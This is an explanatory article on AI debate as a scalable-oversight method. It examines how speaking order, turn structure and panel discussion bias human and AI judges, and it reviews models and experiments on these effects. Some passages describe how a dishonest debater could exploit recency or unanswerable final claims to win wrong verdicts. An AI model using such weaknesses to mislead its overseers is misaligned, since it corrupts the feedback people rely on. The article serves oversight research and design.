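# Order of arguments and timing of discussion in AI debates judged by humans

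## What an AI debate is and where timing enters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge or panel decides which is right. Developers can then train the systems on the verdict by rewarding the winner. Judges take in the arguments one after another, and panel members can start their discussion before the arguments have finished or only afterwards. Both the order of the arguments and the timing of the discussion could affect the verdict and whether it is correct.

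"Debate" also refers to a technique in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this technique from debate before a judge because it has no judge to persuade.

### Why a person has to judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot, even when the AI system explains it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of giving accurate feedback when judges have limited skill and time. An independent source of truth can't replace the judges because, as Irving and Askell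 (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, developers who had one would train on it directly.

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the original game the debaters choose their answers and may agree, but experiments usually assign one side the right answer and the other a wrong one. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

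Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead until Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stops listening partway can feel quite sure of either place, depending on when they stop. For this reason, the debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready.

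There is a formal version of this. Let $H$ stand for the judge, a procedure that takes the question $q$ and the debaters' statements and returns a winner. With one statement $x$ from Alice and one reply $y$ from Bob, Alice wins if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another alternation. With a number of rounds polynomial in the length of the question, best play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single unopposed answer gets only as far as NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. But the proof leaves the theorist free to pick a suitable $H$. Human judges come as they are, and a person may well give $x$ more or less weight because it came first.

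Debate therefore depends heavily on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach human judges. Order effects and badly timed discussion could each make that assumption fail. Irving and Askell suspected that debate corrects the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the biases of judges below it, though they offered this only as an intuition.

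### Who speaks when

Order can matter even when the judge has no psychology. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels, six in total. One argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. When the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 81.5% of games if it moved second and 67.4% if it moved first. When the dishonest program had to commit to a digit, the gap shrank to 90.4% against 87.4%.

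The classifier received all the revealed pixels at once, so the order in which they were revealed could not itself affect its judgment. The second player had an advantage because whoever moves second knows more when choosing a move, and can always ignore the previous move and play whatever the first player would have played. With a human judge, the way people weigh what they hear early and late could also create an advantage. If second speakers win more often before human judges, we can't tell from that alone which source is responsible.

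Designers can separate them through the turn structure. In a debate with sequential turns, the second debater reads the first debater's text before replying in the same round. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write without seeing each other's text for that round, so neither has an informational advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns because earlier evidence suggested that sequential turns favour the second speaker.

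Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge reads one side's text first. Carro and colleagues therefore made two versions of every debate, with the order of arguments swapped in each round, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. Swapping the order cancels a position effect on average over many judges, but it doesn't remove the effect on a single judge, who still reads one side first. Irving and colleagues had suggested a stronger remedy, in which the same judge compares two debates with the speaking roles reversed, but this doubles the reading.

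Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In Carro and colleagues' version, the judge and the consultant exchange messages for as many rounds as a debate would have, and the judge asks questions to try to draw out the correct answer. Consultancy shows how well judges do with one persuasive adviser that nobody contradicts.

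Debates also differ in what the judge may do. In a static debate the judge reads a finished transcript, while in an interactive debate the judge can question the debaters as they argue. Irving and Askell saw this difference in informal trials with human experts as debaters. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson judged but hardly took part, misunderstood the question, and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected an easy mistake. In the next trial, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and both this judge and the people who later read the transcript identified the honest side. These trials show how a misunderstanding can go uncorrected when the judge has no chance to voice it, though two informal debates on different questions prove very little. One drawback of interaction with human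 debaters is that a live judge can pick up on hesitation or facial expression, clues that an AI debater would not give, so Irving and Askell also showed the finished transcript to people who had not been in the room.

### One session from start to finish

Two experiments from 2026 together illustrate a whole judging session. One question from the materials of Carro and colleagues is whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. The first answer is correct, but someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the second.

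The designer of a debate can ask the judge to pick an answer and state a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading any argument. Without this prior opinion, a correct verdict might only reflect what the judge already knew, but asking for it makes the judge commit to a view before either side has spoken. The designer can instead get a baseline by giving a separate group of people the question without the arguments.

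The designer next decides who opens the debate and how much an opening may argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged debates about detective stories in which the first two turns could only present facts that favoured the speaker's side, without accusing anyone. Side A always spoke first. It accused the real culprit in two of the four stories and an innocent suspect in the other two, so that the fixed order would not always help or always hurt the side that was right.

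In the next four turns, each side made its accusation and then rebutted the other's. Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the rebuttals, so the last speaker could reinterpret the case but not introduce evidence that the opponent had no turn left to answer. Designers also set the number and length of rounds. Carro and colleagues, for example, allowed each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Designers also decide what the judge may do during the debate. Liu and colleagues made participants read every turn in order, with a minimum time on each, before they could give a verdict. This prevents judges from voting early, but they may still have privately made up their minds at the third turn.

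An interim rating would reveal this. Irving and colleagues recommended asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, because if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate is not working. But an interim rating also makes the judge take a position before she has heard the whole case, and she may feel bound to defend it later.

If there is a panel, the main choice is when its members may talk to each other. Early discussion happens before they have heard all the arguments, and final deliberation happens after. Carro and colleagues used final deliberation. Each judge first recorded a private ballot, which is a verdict and a confidence level given before learning the others' views. Groups of two to four people then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.

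The vote comes last. The designer can require a consensus, let each judge give a separate final answer, take the majority answer, or use confidence-weighted voting, which counts each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. The designer also decides whether to count the votes cast before the discussion or after it.

### Order effects and early lock-in

A judge shows a primacy effect when they give more weight to what they heard first, and a recency effect when they give more weight to what they heard last. Early lock-in means that the judge settles on an answer before the case is complete and then fails to revise it when later evidence warrants a change. Liu and colleagues use a related term, anchoring, for the tendency to adjust later judgments towards the first piece of information received.

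Primacy and lock-in overlap, but a judge can show one without the other. She may keep an open mind to the end and still remember the opening best. Deciding early is not an error if nothing she hears afterward should change her mind.

It's hard to spot any of this from a verdict. Suppose the vacation debate ends with Bob's remark about expedited passports, and that Bali really is the better choice. A judge would pick Bali if they always sided with the last speaker, if they weighed all four statements properly, or if they settled on Bali at the second statement and ignored the rest. To tell these judges apart, an experimenter needs to present the same arguments in a different order or collect ratings during the debate, and preferably both. To determine which of them are reliable, the experimenter also needs questions with known answers.

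### Agreement is not accuracy

When a debate has several judges, they can also converge on the wrong answer, so their agreement is not a measure of accuracy. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tim judge the debate on supersonic aircraft. On their private ballots, Ruth votes for the correct answer with confidence 90, while Sam and Tim vote for the wrong one with confidence 40 and 45. A simple majority vote picks the wrong answer, two to one, but weighting the votes by confidence picks the correct one, 90 to 85. Suppose the judges then discuss the debate, and Ruth gives way because she is outnumbered. The panel is now unanimous and wrong, and an observer who saw only the final vote would take this for a strong result. If the discussion had started before the private ballots, Ruth might never have recorded her confidence of 90, and no voting method could then have recovered the correct answer.

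Irving and Askell also caution, based on Condorcet's jury theorem, that adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate if each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three judges and about 71% with seven. If each is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 35% and 29%. The independence this calculation assumes is hard to maintain once the judges have talked.

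### What researchers have asked

Irving and Askell asked social scientists how well people judge by default, whether good judges can be distinguished from bad ones, whether skill in one domain carries over to another, and whether training helps. They also asked which questions people answer best, which restrictions would make debate easier to judge, and how people can work together to judge better. None of these seven questions mentions speaking order. The last is the closest to the question of timing, because in it they contrast discussing an answer as a group with peer review afterward, and mention the Delphi technique, a structured way of running teams of forecasters.

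The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took up these ideas in its research agenda. In *Cognitive Science* (2025), AISI asks whether the chance to discuss preferences before assigning a rating improves alignment, and notes that discussion can have outsize effects on a group's accuracy. The phrase "before assigning a rating" doesn't specify whether the panel talks after hearing every argument or only half of them. AISI also asks whether more time to reflect helps or hurts overall, given that slower judging produces less training data. It suggests that more time isn't always better, because a judge who knows her own limits well would decide both the very easy and the very hard cases quickly.

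Juries are a useful comparison because they too are laypeople who hear two opposing sides in a set order, often on matters they could not investigate themselves, and must then discuss the case and vote. Unlike AI debates, trials have human advocates and usually have no known correct answer against which to score the verdict.

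## Formal models of order effects and early agreement

Jurors and debate judges revise their opinions as they hear evidence, and a panel must then combine several opinions into one verdict. Psychologists have modelled how each new piece of evidence changes one person's belief. Condorcet's jury theorem models panels whose members vote independently, and a theory from economics models people who vote publicly, one after another. All three are simple enough to work through by hand, and they give a rough idea of how much speaking order and early agreement could worsen verdicts.

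### How one judge's belief moves

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which a person starts from a current belief, the anchor, and shifts it whenever a new item of evidence arrives. Let $S_k$ be the belief after $k$ items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $s(x_k)$ be the strength of item $k$, from $-1$ (entirely against) to $1$ (entirely in favour). Then

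$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,].$$

$R$ is the reference point, the value that the person treats as neutral. For evidence that counts for or against a claim, $R = 0$. The weight $w_k$ depends on the current belief and on the direction of the evidence:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if the item is favourable,} \\ \alpha\,S_{k-1} & \text{if the item is unfavourable.} \end{cases}$$

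The parameters $\beta$ and $\alpha$ measure the person's sensitivity to favourable and unfavourable evidence, respectively, and each runs from 0 to 1. These weights produce a contrast effect, in which negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive information raises a strong belief less (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

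In an example debate, $S$ is the judge's belief that side A is right, and it starts at 0.5. Each side makes one argument of strength 0.6, and both sensitivities are 1. If A speaks first, the belief rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, and B's reply lowers it to $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. If B speaks first, the belief falls to 0.2, and A's reply raises it to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. In both orders the judge reads the same two arguments but sides with whoever spoke last. This recency comes from the contrast effect. B's argument removes 0.48 from a belief of 0.8, but would have removed only 0.30 from a belief of 0.5.

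If A's argument has strength $p$ and B's has strength $d$, the two orders lead to final beliefs that differ by $\alpha\beta p d$, whatever the judge initially believed. In the example, the difference is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Recency should therefore be largest when both sides argue well. Order makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way. For example, two favourable items of strength 0.6 and 0.3 take the judge from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

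More rounds don't help. If A and B exchange two more pairs of equally strong arguments, the judge's belief in A rises to 0.72 after A's last turn and falls to 0.29 after B's. By Irving and colleagues' standard, this debate isn't working. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, two equally strong opposing arguments would cancel and leave the judge at 0.5 whichever came first.

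### When the model predicts primacy

The model produces primacy only if later evidence counts for less. Hogarth and Einhorn allowed for this by letting sensitivity decline over a long series, as people tire or lose interest. Suppose both sensitivities are 1 for the opening argument but 0.5 for the reply. The judge now ends at 0.56 if A opens and at 0.44 if B opens, so the opening speaker has the advantage. The effect switches from recency to primacy when sensitivity to the reply falls below 0.625. Early lock-in is the extreme case, in which sensitivity drops to zero after the first argument and the judge stays at 0.8 or 0.2 whatever the other side writes.

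Order effects also depend on when the judge has to answer. Everything so far assumes step-by-step processing, where the judge updates after each item. In end-of-sequence processing, the judge forms one overall impression of the evidence and adjusts once. If that impression gives the two arguments equal weight, they cancel and order has no effect. For short, simple series, though, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy, because the first item tends to become the anchor for the rest. When the material is complicated, they expected people to update step by step even if they are asked for a rating only at the end, because they can't hold all of it in mind at once.

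AI debates are usually complex and long. The model predicts that complexity favors recency and length favors primacy, so either result would fit the model unless researchers measure the sensitivities separately. Its predictions are firmer for short exchanges, which are what researchers have mostly tested.

### Testing the belief-adjustment model

Accounting researchers took up the model early because auditors also collect evidence piece by piece. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out the prediction that order has no effect when the evidence is all positive or all negative. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the items conflicted, and stronger recency when they were further apart in value, which fits the formula $\alpha\beta pd$. The effect persisted after training meant to help people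 understand the task.

An experiment with 291 undergraduates at Indiana University lets us check the size of the predicted gaps more closely. The students read short invented cases of robbery, larceny or burglary and estimated the probability of guilt three times: before any evidence, after hearing one side, and after hearing both. Their average estimate started at 0.46. It ended at 0.54 when a strong prosecution came before a strong defence, and at 0.69 in the reverse order. From the ratings students gave after hearing one side, we can estimate how strong they found it, put those strengths into the formula, and compare the gaps it predicts with the observed ones.

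| Evidence | Gap from the formula | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prosecution, strong defence | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Weak prosecution, strong defence | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Strong prosecution, weak defence | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Weak prosecution, weak defence | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The formula gets the direction right every time, but the sizes only roughly. It overstates recency when both sides are strong and understates it when both are weak. Another version of the model, in which each item pulls the belief towards the item's own value, does worse on the strongest pairing. Even when fitted to the students' ratings, it predicts a gap of 0.32, more than twice the real one.

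Those participants were students judging invented cases a few sentences long. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tested 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training on summaries of real Polish criminal cases. Each of the six cases had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and participants rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 1 after reading both. Ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last, by 0.21 among lay people, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that legal experience protects against order effects.

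For half of the cases, participants also rated the first part before reading the second. This made their final ratings more extreme in the direction of the second part. Hogarth and Einhorn's model could explain this, since an interim rating forces people to update step by step. Wojciechowski and colleagues prefer a model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but not its physics, and in which answering a question changes a person's mental state. Under either explanation, asking debate judges for ratings after each turn to detect recency may also increase it. Asking too often can also have the opposite effect. In earlier work that Wojciechowski and colleagues cite, more frequent intermediate judgments made people less likely to abandon their initial belief about a suspect.

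The experiment's main weakness is that participants took the booklets home, so nobody could check that they read the two parts in order. Both effects appeared in the first session of a supervised repeat with psychology students. Three weeks later, the same students read lightly disguised versions of the cases, and only the order effect appeared again.

Recency does not appear in every test. In one experiment, 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Their final estimate was 0.51 if they saw the laboratory results last and 0.59 if they saw the history and physical examination last. But Wojciechowski and colleagues report that the order effect was absent when other researchers re-examined this task with a different presentation format. One suggested reason is that the earlier work had asked for an initial judgment, which may have served as an anchor.

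### Does practice remove the effect?

Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, attribute recency to overreaction by people who don't yet trust their own beliefs. They had 140 students play the commander of a naval ship deciding whether an approaching aircraft was friendly. The students received two clues, the aircraft's route and its response to a warning, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 after each. Before training, their final rating was 41.9 when a good clue came before a bad one and 50.8 in the reverse order. The students then worked through blocks of 36 practice trials in which they could learn each aircraft's true identity, and by the third block the gap had disappeared. Wang and colleagues think this happened because people react less to each new item as they grow more confident. In the belief-adjustment model, this means lower $\alpha$ and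 $\beta$, which make the gap smaller.

This result may not be robust. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments with a very similar task, in which participants classified planes as hostile or commercial using the same kinds of clue and received feedback. The results still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. Even if practice does work, it requires feedback, which debate judges can get on training questions with known answers but not on the questions for which developers want debate. Whether the benefit would carry over to those questions is unknown.

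### Recency without a contrast effect

Finding recency doesn't prove that the belief-adjustment model is the right explanation. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* derives it from a different mistake, in which people give too little weight to what they already believed. In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim), such a person updates by

$$L_k = \omega_1 L_{k-1} + \omega_2 \ell_k,$$

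where $L_{k-1}$ is the old belief and $\ell_k$ is the new evidence. A perfect Bayesian has both weights equal to 1. If $\omega_1$ is below 1, the person discounts the first item again at every later step, and the last item counts most. Changing only $\omega_2$ makes a person over- or underreact to everything equally and produces no order effect.

Suppose that $\omega_1 = 0.7$, $\omega_2 = 1$, and each debater's argument should shift the odds by a factor of four. Starting from even odds, the judge ends at about 0.40 if A speaks first and 0.60 if A speaks last. This resembles the belief-adjustment model's result, but with a smaller order effect. The two models make different predictions when one debater makes a strong argument and a weak one without interruption. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the order of these arguments doesn't matter, but a judge who neglects their prior belief is persuaded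 more if the strong one comes last. An experimenter could therefore test which model fits better by shuffling arguments within a single turn. This would also show whether debaters can exploit the order of their own points as well as the order of speakers.

Order effects also vary between people. In a recent laboratory experiment on belief updating, order mattered for only a quarter to a third of the participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they believed. An average gap of 0.10 could therefore come from a small shift in every judge or a large shift in a few. A majority vote corrects for a few erratic judges much better than for a bias that all of them share.

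### Why arguments are harder to model than clues

Most of these experiments used clues that mean the same thing in either position, but the meaning of an argument in a debate often depends on its position. In the vacation example from Irving and colleagues, Bob's remark about expedited passports has no force until Alice has raised the passport problem. If a judge moves towards Bob after hearing it, much of that shift may be justified, because he has answered her objection and she hasn't answered him. The model gives each item a fixed strength, so it can't distinguish a successful rebuttal from a recency effect. It fits opening statements best, especially when the debaters give them simultaneously.

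Judges also know that debaters are advocates. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), participants saw evidence from two speakers, one who wanted them to answer "long" and one who wanted them to answer "short". When the two pieces of evidence were equally strong, participants gave more weight to the second, which is a recency effect in a setting a little closer to debate. The title refers to a different effect, in which a weak argument from a partisan can move listeners away from the partisan's side because they infer that the partisan had nothing better to offer. Evidence that mildly favours a claim then lowers belief in it, which the belief-adjustment formula rules out if we take the evidence's strength at face value.

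A Bayesian model of the judge can also account for order effects if the order itself counts as information. Wojciechowski and colleagues object that this explains the effects only after the fact, because it does not predict when to expect recency, primacy or neither. Their objection seems right when an experimenter shuffles the evidence at random, but it is weaker for a debate with sequential turns. There, the second speaker has read the first speaker's argument, so a judge has good reason to infer something from a failure to answer it.

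### Independent votes and shared errors

Condorcet's theorem, which dates from 1785, gives the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers. If an odd number $n$ of judges err independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For five judges who are each right 60% of the time, we add the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right: $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$. The majority is right about 68% of the time, and with fifteen judges this rises to 79%. If each judge's chance of being right, $p$, is above one half, the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

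The panel's advantage depends mostly on the assumption that judges err independently. If all five judges make exactly the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge and is right 60% of the time. It is more realistic to assume that judges share some of their errors. Suppose the transcript leaves a common impression that is right 60% of the time, and each judge has an even chance of adopting it. Otherwise, the judge forms an independent view, also right 60% of the time. A panel of five is then right 63% of the time, and a panel of fifteen only 62%. The larger panel does worse because, when the common impression is wrong, each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely.

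Uneven difficulty can even make a panel less accurate than a single judge. If judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, where the dishonest debater has a particularly good trick, a single judge averages 60% but a panel of five averages 58%. An average accuracy above one half on a mixed set of questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a panel will beat a single judge.

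Order effects are another source of shared error, since all the judges on a panel normally read the same transcript in the same order. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when the honest side speaks last and 50% when it speaks first, and the two orders are equally common. The average is again 60%. If the whole panel reads the same version, a panel of five is right 67% of the time and a panel of fifteen about 72%. If the designer tosses a coin for each judge to decide which side goes first, the votes become independent again and the figures return to 68% and 79%. This takes almost no extra work with simultaneous turns, where Carro and colleagues already produce both versions of every debate. It isn't possible with sequential turns, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers.

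Condorcet's theorem has no place for discussion, so among real voting procedures it fits private ballots best.

### Voting in public, one after another

Judges may instead announce their votes in turn, each hearing the earlier votes before speaking. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, analyses this situation. An information cascade begins when the earlier votes outweigh anything a judge could have learned privately, so the judge copies them and ignores their own evidence.

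The judges stay the same. Each has a private impression of the debate, called a signal, that is right 60% of the time. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, everyone reasons correctly, and an undecided judge follows their own signal.

The first judge votes according to their signal. The second does too, even if the two signals disagree and the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two votes therefore reveal two signals. If both are for A, the third judge votes for A whatever their own signal, since two signals outweigh one. That vote reveals nothing about the third judge's signal, so the fourth judge is in the same position and also votes for A, as does everyone after that. If the first two votes split, they cancel, and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

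Each pair of votes therefore has three possible outcomes. With probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$ a correct cascade begins, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$ a wrong one begins, and with probability 0.48 the votes split and the process restarts. A panel of five can go through this twice, and if both pairs split, the fifth judge decides. The majority is right with probability

$$0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.36 + 0.48^2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.671.$$

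For larger panels the figure approaches $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, about 69%, and never exceeds it.

| Judges | Independent votes | Public votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 15 | 79% | 69% |
| Very many | near 100% | 69% |

Public voting doesn't lower accuracy on a panel of three judges, but lowers it by about one percentage point with five judges and nearly ten with fifteen. In this model, early public votes mainly harm large panels, which have more independent information to lose.

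Public voting also makes agreement much weaker evidence. A unanimous panel of five is right 88% of the time if the judges vote independently, but only 69% of the time if they vote in public. That 69% would be the same for fifteen or fifty judges, because every judge after the second copies the first two.

These results depend on what the second judge does when their signal conflicts with the first vote. If they toss a coin, the accuracy of a panel of five falls from 67% to 63%. If they defer to the first judge, every later judge copies that vote too, and the panel is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. A deferential panel of five could therefore lose eight percentage points of accuracy by voting in public, much more than the table suggests.

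### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one ball, which indicated the right urn two times in three, and then announced a guess to the others. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses leaned far enough to one side to justify one. So people sometimes abandoned their own evidence after hearing only a few earlier guesses.

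However, participants follow others less often than the theory requires. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments and looked at situations in which participants would have earned the most by following others against their own signal. On average they earned 53% of the possible payoffs, barely more than random guessing would have earned, because they relied too heavily on what they had seen themselves. This costs them money but helps later voters, because a vote that reflects a private signal gives those voters new information. A real panel of fifteen might therefore fall between the 69% of the theory and the 79% of independent voting.

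Participants in the urn experiments saw other people's guesses but not their reasons, whereas judges who discuss a debate can say which argument persuaded them and how sure they are. A judge who explains that B never answered the main objection gives the others far more information than a vote would, and this could stop a wrong cascade before it starts. But each urn participant saw a separate draw, while debate judges all read the same text. The second judge may agree with the first only because the same paragraph misled them both, so a cascade between debate judges would rest on even less information than one in the urn experiments. Panel members may also go along with a majority just because it is the majority, and the theory doesn't include this kind of conformity.

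In the cascade model, judges have all their private evidence before anyone votes, whereas with early discussion they state a view halfway through and then hear more arguments together. This would pose little risk to perfectly rational judges. They would know that a cascade rests on a lead of just two signals, which makes the odds in its favour only 2.25 to 1, so a later argument that shifted the odds the other way by more than that factor would reverse the whole panel's view. Judges would lock in early only if they made some further mistake, such as defending a position because they had already taken it, or counting copied votes as independent. A judge who made the second mistake on hearing fifteen unanimous votes would put the odds at about 438 to 1, which hardly any closing argument could overcome. The recency found in mock juries that talked early suggests that such lock-in isn't inevitable.

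## Experiments on turn order with a single judge

Debaters respond to each other's arguments, so only experiments with debates can show whether the order effects found with separate clues also occur in debates. The experiments that compared turn orders directly used AI models as judges. Those with human judges kept the turn order fixed and varied other things, such as whether the judge could ask questions. The results from AI judges are indirect evidence about people, because a language model receives the whole transcript at once, while a person reads from top to bottom, gets tired and may decide halfway through.

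### Speaking second, appearing first and having the last word

A debater speaks second if they read the opponent's text before writing their own in the same round, which can help them even with an unbiased judge. A debater appears first if their text is at the top of the page, where the judge reads it first. This layout can affect the verdict only through the way the judge reads. A debater has the last word if the opponent has no turn left to answer their final text, which lets them make a claim there that the opponent can't refute.

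In a standard sequential debate, the debater who speaks second also appears second and has the last word. Other formats pull these positions apart. Suppose A's text is at the top of the page:

| Format | Reads the opponent's text before replying | Appears first | Has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential turns | B | A | B |
| Sequential turns, plus a closing turn for A | B | A | A |
| Simultaneous turns | Neither | A, or B after a swap | Neither: both final texts go unanswered |

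Simultaneous turns still allow unanswered claims, since both sides can make one in the final round. They can also mislead judges who don't know that the debaters wrote their texts at the same time. If A's final text raises an objection and B's text just below it doesn't address the objection, B seems to have no answer, even though B hadn't seen it. Designers who use simultaneous turns should explain this to the judge.

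### Sequential against simultaneous turns

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two turn styles as part of a large Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets, which covered areas including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science. Two copies of a model, named Alice and Bob, argued for opposing answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Alice's text always came before Bob's. The judges were AI models from 2023 and 2024, some of them much weaker than the debaters. In the sequential version, Bob might have had an advantage because he could rebut Alice's final argument but she could not rebut his. However, the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the turn styles, which Kenton and colleagues took as a sign that the asymmetry is unimportant.

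A year later, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reported a clear advantage for the second speaker. The study used 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four AI models debated each other in all six pairings. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a single weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates, with the two models taking turns to open. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and more than 162 only about one time in fifty. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would produce. The exception was the most lopsided pairing,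 in which OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 76% of debates.

These results can both be right, because accuracy and win rates measure different things. Let $a_2$ be the judge's accuracy when the honest debater speaks second, and $a_1$ the accuracy when the honest debater speaks first. If both orders are equally common, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}, \qquad \text{second speaker's win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_2 - a_1}{2}.$$

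An order effect widens the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The win rate reflects the full gap, but accuracy averages over both orders, which cancels most of the effect.

For example, suppose a judge without any order bias would be right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the judge's impression varies from debate to debate along a bell curve, and that order bias shifts it by a constant amount towards the second speaker. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raises accuracy to 82% when the honest debater speaks second and lowers it to 66% when the honest debater speaks first. The second speaker then wins 58% of debates, but overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, to just over 74%. Kenton and colleagues had 640 questions in their five text-only tasks without a source article. A sample of that size measures accuracy only to within about three percentage points either way,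 so they could easily have missed a loss this small.

Such a bias still matters to a developer who rewards the winner of each debate. In the example, the honest debater loses 34% of debates when it opens and 18% when it replies, so many of the wrong rewards come from the speaking order. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one side overall, but the individual errors remain in the training data.

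The design of the 2025 experiment allows another explanation of the second speaker's advantage. In the sequential debates, the opener also chose which side to argue, and the second speaker had to take the other one. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues had written to clash with the view the model had expressed earlier. Openers often switched to the side that this fictional judge would like. But the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not share that outlook, so openers may have ended up with the less convincing side in many debates. The side clearly mattered, since the judge picked the same one in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question. Assigning the sides at random would solve this problem, but letting the other model open doesn't, because whoever opens still chooses the side.

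The format also affected which debaters looked stronger. Carro and colleagues summarised each model's results in an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. GPT-4o rated 6 points below Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential debates but 53 points above it in simultaneous ones, a lead that corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. This could mean that some models are better at replying and others at arguing without anything to reply to, though the different ways of assigning sides could also explain some of the change.

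Neither experiment shows how large the second speaker's advantage is with human judges, but the 2025 result led Carro and colleagues to use simultaneous turns in their later experiment with people.

### What swapping the positions can cancel

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found strong position biases in their AI judges, so they had the judges assess every debate twice, with the two sides' texts swapped the second time. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias. An untuned version of GPT-4 always picked the answer labelled A. GPT-4-Turbo was more stable, but it sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

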